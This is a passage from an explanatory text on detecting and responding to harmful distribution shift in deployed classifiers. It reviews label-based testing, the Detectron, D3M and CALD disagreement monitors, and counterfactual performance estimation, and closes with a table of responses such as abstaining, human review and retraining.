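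A test set can become unreliable even if none of its examples enter the training data. Suppose the car maker tries 20 training mixtures that produce models equally good at handling snow, and chooses the one with the best score on the snow pictures. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the chosen model will look about 1.9 points better than it is, on average. The real bias will often be smaller, because the models are tested on the same pictures and their scores are usually correlated. The car maker should still test the chosen model on snow pictures that weren't used to choose it.

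A developer with only a few kinds of shifted data can leave out one kind at a time, train on the rest and test on the kind left out. The results estimate how well the broader training prepares a model for a new but similar kind of shift. Testing a final model trained on all of these kinds requires a further kind, which the developer should set aside before broadening the training data.

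## Judging a model already in use

A reference-model test evaluates the reference model, but the model a company uses will usually differ from it in training data, size and training method. The operator therefore has to decide how far to trust the result when applying it to the deployed model, and should test the deployed model itself where possible.

### Carrying a verdict over to another model

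An unmitigated shift is a risk for any model that might have the same gap in its training data. If a road classifier trained only on day pictures fails at night, other road classifiers might too. But a deployed classifier may have been trained on thousands of night pictures, which could have removed the problem, much as the sketches and paintings in CLIP's web data helped CLIP. If the operator knows that the deployed model's training data included examples of the shifted data, the control model's score predicts the deployed model's performance better than the reference model's score does.

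A mitigated shift can still cause a deployed model to fail. Suppose the reference model performs well in snow because its training pictures came from 40 cities and included fog, rain and dusk. A deployed model trained only on pictures from one sunny city may fail in snow, even if it is much larger than the reference model.

Matching the deployed model's training data isn't enough to establish whether a shift will make that model fail, as the differing verdicts on the MOOD guard models showed. An operator can learn more by training reference models of several sizes and designs. If they all fail under a shift, the deployed model probably needs testing on that shift first. If only some fail, the outcome depends on details the operator may not know.

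### Testing with labels

An operator with labelled examples of the shifted data can run the deployed model on them and measure R_Q directly. Calculating D also requires held-out reference data, which an operator who bought the model may not have. The operator can instead use a labelled batch from an earlier period of acceptable performance, as Leest and colleagues do, or set a limit on R_Q itself.

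The number of labels needed depends heavily on how close the model's error rate is to the limit the operator sets. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the model is wrong on fewer than 10% of the requests it answers. Even if the model makes no mistakes in the sample, this takes 29 labels, because a model with a 10% error rate would get 28 in a row right slightly more than 5% of the time. If the true error rate is 5%, 179 labels give an 80% chance of passing the test, according to *Available Guardrails*. Passing the test separately for each of 50 groups, such as different tools or types of patient, takes 450 labels per group. If the error rate in each group is 9% instead of 5%, it takes 13,407 labels per group.

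The labelled examples also have to be a random sample of the shifted data. Labels that come only from customer complaints would make the model look worse than it is. Other labels arrive too late to prevent harm. For example, a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults.

### Detectron

Ordinary shift tests need no labels, but they also raise alarms about harmless shifts. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, looks for a more specific sign of trouble: new inputs for which the training data leave the answer open. It works in four steps:

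1. Take the deployed classifier f, its training data and a batch of new inputs without labels.
2. Train further classifiers to stay accurate on the training data while contradicting f on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Repeat this with batches of familiar inputs to find the normal level of disagreement.
4. Raise an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is abnormally high.

Suppose the new classifiers can match the road classifier's accuracy on the training data while disagreeing with it on 5 of 100 unseen day pictures at most, but on as many as 40 of 100 night pictures. Then several rules evidently fit the daytime data but give different answers at night, and the road classifier may have learned the wrong one.

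The method assumes that the correct rule for labelling inputs hasn't changed. If that rule is among the classifiers that fit the training data, f's error on the new batch cannot exceed the largest disagreement between f and any of those classifiers, because f's error is its disagreement with the correct rule. Low disagreement therefore means low error, provided that the search found the classifier that disagrees with f most.

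High disagreement is harder to interpret. The road classifier could be right about every night picture while the classifiers trained to contradict it are wrong. Detectron would then raise an alarm even though the shift was mitigated. An alarm is evidence that the training data don't determine the answers. That is a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't prove there are any.

Detectron is also awkward to run because the operator must keep the training data, which may be private, and fine-tune classifiers for every new batch.

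### D3M

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both drawbacks. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), replaces the extra training with random sampling. The classifier's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The average over this range gives the classifier's normal answer, and random draws from the range give alternative answers.

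Before deployment, D3M takes a batch of held-out familiar inputs and draws 5,000 sets of alternative answers. It calculates how often each set disagrees with the normal answers and records the highest rate. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high that rate usually gets. During deployment, D3M calculates the highest rate for a batch of new inputs in the same way and raises an alarm if it is above, say, 90% of the recorded rates. That cut-off is meant to produce false alarms on about 10% of batches with no shift.

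The table compares detection rates for three harmful shifts, with the cut-off set to give a 10% false alarm rate. The heart disease data come from new hospitals, the CIFAR-10.1 photographs are a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and the tumour images are from Camelyon17. Black Box Shift Detection (BBSD) is an ordinary shift test that compares the classifier's outputs on old and new data.

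| Shift | New inputs | BBSD | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| | 50 | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 37% | 40% |
| | 50 | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Tumour images | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| | 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

D3M detected each of the three shifts at least 91% of the time with 100 new inputs and at least 99% of the time with 200. Both disagreement methods detected the subtle change in CIFAR-10.1 far more often than BBSD did.

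D3M's results are somewhat optimistic, however. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly for high detection on these shifts. They also kept starting new training runs until ten had a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and counted only those ten. Even among these, the shift-detection rate on the heart disease data with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. An operator can check the false-alarm rate before deployment and discard a bad run, but can't choose settings using a harmful shift that hasn't happened yet.

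The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records from more than 200,000 patients, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on earlier records and tested it on later ones, its performance barely fell and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, its performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. The first result is more useful because it shows D3M raising few alarms under a real change that did little harm.

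#### What the theory guarantees

The paper proves that an idealised two-class version of D3M has a low false-alarm rate under "non-deteriorating" shifts. A shift is non-deteriorating if no classifier that is about as accurate as the deployed model f on familiar data disagrees with f more often on the new data. This is stricter than requiring f's own error not to rise. A flexible model class contains so many classifiers that almost any shift will fail the condition, so the guarantee rarely applies to harmless shifts for large neural networks.

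The paper also gives a condition under which a rise in disagreement would prove that f's error had risen. The rise must be at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is an upper bound on the classifiers' error on familiar data and κ is at least as large as the total variation distance, the greatest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Disagreement between two classifiers is one such event, so the rise can never exceed κ. The condition therefore can't hold under any shift, and only the experiments can support treating disagreement as a sign of harm.

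The idealised test is also weak if the deployed classifier is poor. Many different classifiers will then match its accuracy, and they may already disagree with it as much on familiar data as on new data. If they do, the test detects harmful shifts about as often as it raises false alarms, and a larger batch doesn't help.

An operator should also expect many alarms to be false if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 batches contain a harmful shift and 950 contain no shift. With a detection rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the operator will get 37 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 28% of alarms will be correct.

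### CALD

Prior-fitted networks (PFNs), a newer kind of model for tabular data, take labelled examples and unlabelled rows as input and predict the missing labels in a single pass. Their weights stay the same from task to task, so methods that train or sample alternative classifiers for one task don't suit them well. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea of disagreement to two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, in *When to Trust a PFN*. They called the method Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD).

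CALD uses a small labelled set of familiar rows, called the anchor, and a batch of new rows without labels. It records the model's answers for the new rows, then briefly fine-tunes the model's decoder, the part that turns internal features into answers. The fine-tuning minimises

L = L_anchor + L_disagree

where L_anchor is the loss on the anchor's true labels, and L_disagree falls as the model moves away from its original answers on the new rows.

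If the new rows resemble the anchor, these two aims conflict because changing the answers on the new rows also damages the answers on the anchor, so L_anchor stays fairly high. If the new rows are very different, the decoder can change its answers on them with little effect on the anchor, and L_anchor ends up lower. To find the normal range of L_anchor, CALD repeats the fine-tuning with K batches of familiar rows. It raises an alarm if L_anchor for the new batch is in the lowest fraction α of these results.

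For a new batch from the same distribution as the familiar ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

The experiments used α = 0.05 and K = 50, which limits the false alarm rate to about 7%. This limit holds only if the operator fixes the settings in advance. For the main results, the researchers chose the learning rate using data they knew had shifted, so the limit doesn't cover those results. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection, with a false alarm rate close to the limit.

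The limit also doesn't apply to harmless shifts. The researchers tested CALD on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 rows, and classed a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 points. Seven shifts were harmful and seven were harmless. The table gives simple averages of the paper's results for each group.

| Method | Detection on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
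| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Probability of the model's top answer | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth (based on the model's gradients) | 76% | 36% |
| MMD (an ordinary shift test) | 94% | 83% |

CALD raised far fewer unnecessary alarms than the ordinary shift test, but it still raised them on about half of the batches with harmless shifts. In the Adult income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points under the shift, and CALD correctly never raised an alarm, while MMD always did. In bank marketing data, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, a drop just under the threshold for harm, and CALD raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches.

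The paper says that no other method matches CALD's balance between detecting harm and ignoring harmless shifts. It often supports this with the result from whichever of the two models did better on each dataset, but an operator usually has only one model. On the averages above, CALD with TabICL has a better balance than the top-answer probability, though its advantage on harmless shifts is only 12 points. CALD with TabPFN has about the same detection rate as GradOrth but more false alarms. The comparison is rough because the main table gives one result for each competing method rather than one per model.

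Nguyen and colleagues also explain why such a method can't track harm perfectly. A shift changes accuracy only by moving data into or out of the regions where the model makes mistakes, but the anchor loss responds to changes anywhere. In an artificial example, CALD ignored a small harmless shift but flagged larger ones.

The proof that the anchor loss falls under a shift applies only to extremely large shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks tested met its condition. However, the two aims conflicted less on shifted data in nine of the ten, as the explanation predicts.

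### Counterfactual model testing

Detectron, D3M and CALD can flag a drop in performance, but they don't estimate its size. Leest and colleagues estimate it by recreating the observed shift in older, labeled data.

A shift in a model's inputs can come from a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline. Suppose a music service uses a model to predict which customers will cancel, and recorded listening falls sharply one week. Customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. Or their behaviour may not have changed, and the system may have failed to match them with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The inputs could look the same in both cases, but the correct answers would be different.

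Counterfactual testing deals with the two kinds of change separately:

1. Choose a labelled batch from a period when the model performed acceptably.
2. Use the pipeline's own records, such as the number of failed matches, to identify any faults in the current data.
3. Introduce the same faults into the labelled batch. If the customer's age is now missing in 60% of rows, delete it from the same share of the old rows and fill the gaps as the live system does.
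4. Reweight the old rows so that their mix of customers matches the current one, using only variables that the faults haven't affected.
5. Run the model on the altered rows and compare its answers with the known labels.

Treating one kind of change as the other can give a worse estimate of performance than assuming that performance has not changed. In a test on customer cancellations, reweighting alone estimated the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) to within 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed. When the cause was a failed match, its average error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change in performance.

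The next table shows how well the full method predicted accuracy without current labels when some data were missing. The study used twelve prediction tasks from the TableShift collection.

| Data | Assuming no change | Reweighting only | Recreating both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 3.4 points | 2.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Customer cancellations | 13.5 points | 4.9 points | 3.0 points |
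| Loan defaults | 6.7 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |

These average errors in the estimated accuracy are small enough to reveal a drop of 15 points, but too large to tell reliably whether a drop exceeds a margin of 3 points. The researchers also introduced the faults themselves and assumed that the operator had identified them. In a separate test with four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as the operator missed more of them.

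The method estimates performance rather than raising an alarm, so it has no false-alarm or detection rate. In a 12-week demonstration on customer cancellations, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. Reweighting assumes that customers with the same values for the chosen variables behave as they did before. It also can't estimate performance on a completely new group of customers.

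The method can help an operator decide what to repair. In week 6 of the demonstration, many customer profiles had failed to load, but fixing this would have improved the model very little. Correcting a faulty payment code would have helped more. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date activity record would have lowered the F1 score.

### When the correct answers change

Like OOD detectors, all of these methods miss a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same. The model's outputs depend on the inputs, so they show no change either, and

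P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm before the change)

A monitor's detection rate is therefore equal to its false-alarm rate, however many inputs it checks.

The operator may still miss the change if there are too few new labels. *Available Guardrails* tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the requests to a system that classifies users' intentions. The researchers simulated changed answers by turning some confident, correct results into errors. The monitor detected a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, which would be 17 of the study's 150 runs.

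If each probe was one request, the monitor had about 100 labels at that point, and the shift would have added only two or three errors among them. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% with 80% probability takes about 540 labels, even in a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a known starting error. If the operator labels 5% of requests, the system would handle about 10,800 requests while collecting that many labels and make about 270 extra mistakes. Where mistakes are serious, the operator should label a larger share of requests or have people check answers before the system acts on them.

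### Choosing a response

An alarm raised without labels should lead to further testing before any retraining, because the shift may be harmless or the cause may be a fault in the pipeline. Retraining on faulty data could teach the model to depend on the fault, and the model might then do worse once an engineer repairs the pipeline.

Sending cases to a person makes sense when the expected reduction in harm is worth more than the cost of the review. If e_model and e_person are the two error rates, the operator should do so when

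e_model − e_person > cost of a review / cost of a mistake

If a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, review is worthwhile only when the reviewer is more than 2 percentage points more accurate than the model. If a classifier is wrong on 30% of night pictures and a reviewer is wrong on 5%, the reviewer is 25 points more accurate, so review is worthwhile. But a person can't review a car's pictures in time for it to brake, so the car maker would have to stop using the classifier at night or rely on another sensor.

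Abstaining can also make a system much less useful, and adjusting the system without new labels may not make it safe enough. In the out-of-scope test from *Available Guardrails*, the system answered 68.7% of requests after reweighting with estimated instead of exact proportions, but only 86.7% of its answers were right, below the 90% target. When answers changed at a severity of 10%, even fresh labels couldn't restore the guarantee, and the system had to abstain on every request.

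Retraining is most useful when a control model has shown that the extra data help. Preparing a model for change in general is less dependable. The CALD study by Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of TabPFN trained on artificial data that drifted over time. Every harmful shift in the benchmark remained harmful, and performance on three datasets became measurably worse. If a model's performance dropped mostly because the data became harder, human review may be better than retraining.

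The verdicts in the table below refer to the deployed model. A result counts as undecided if it comes from a reference model trained differently or on different data, or from any test without labels, even if that test raises no alarm.

| Response | Mitigated | Unmitigated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model act | Yes, within the conditions tested | Only on inputs that the shift does not affect | Only if mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse |
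| Abstain | Not because of this shift | On shifted inputs, if nobody can review them in time | If a mistake could cause serious harm and nobody can review the answer in time |
| Send to a person | A random sample, as a check | Shifted inputs, if review is worth the cost | Shifted inputs with high stakes, keeping the correct answers as labels |
| Collect labels | A small, continuing sample, to detect changed answers | Enough to retrain the model and test it on separate examples | First priority, until the cause and size of the drop are clear |
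| Retrain | No | Yes, with the shifted kind of data, followed by a fresh test | Not yet; check for pipeline faults first |
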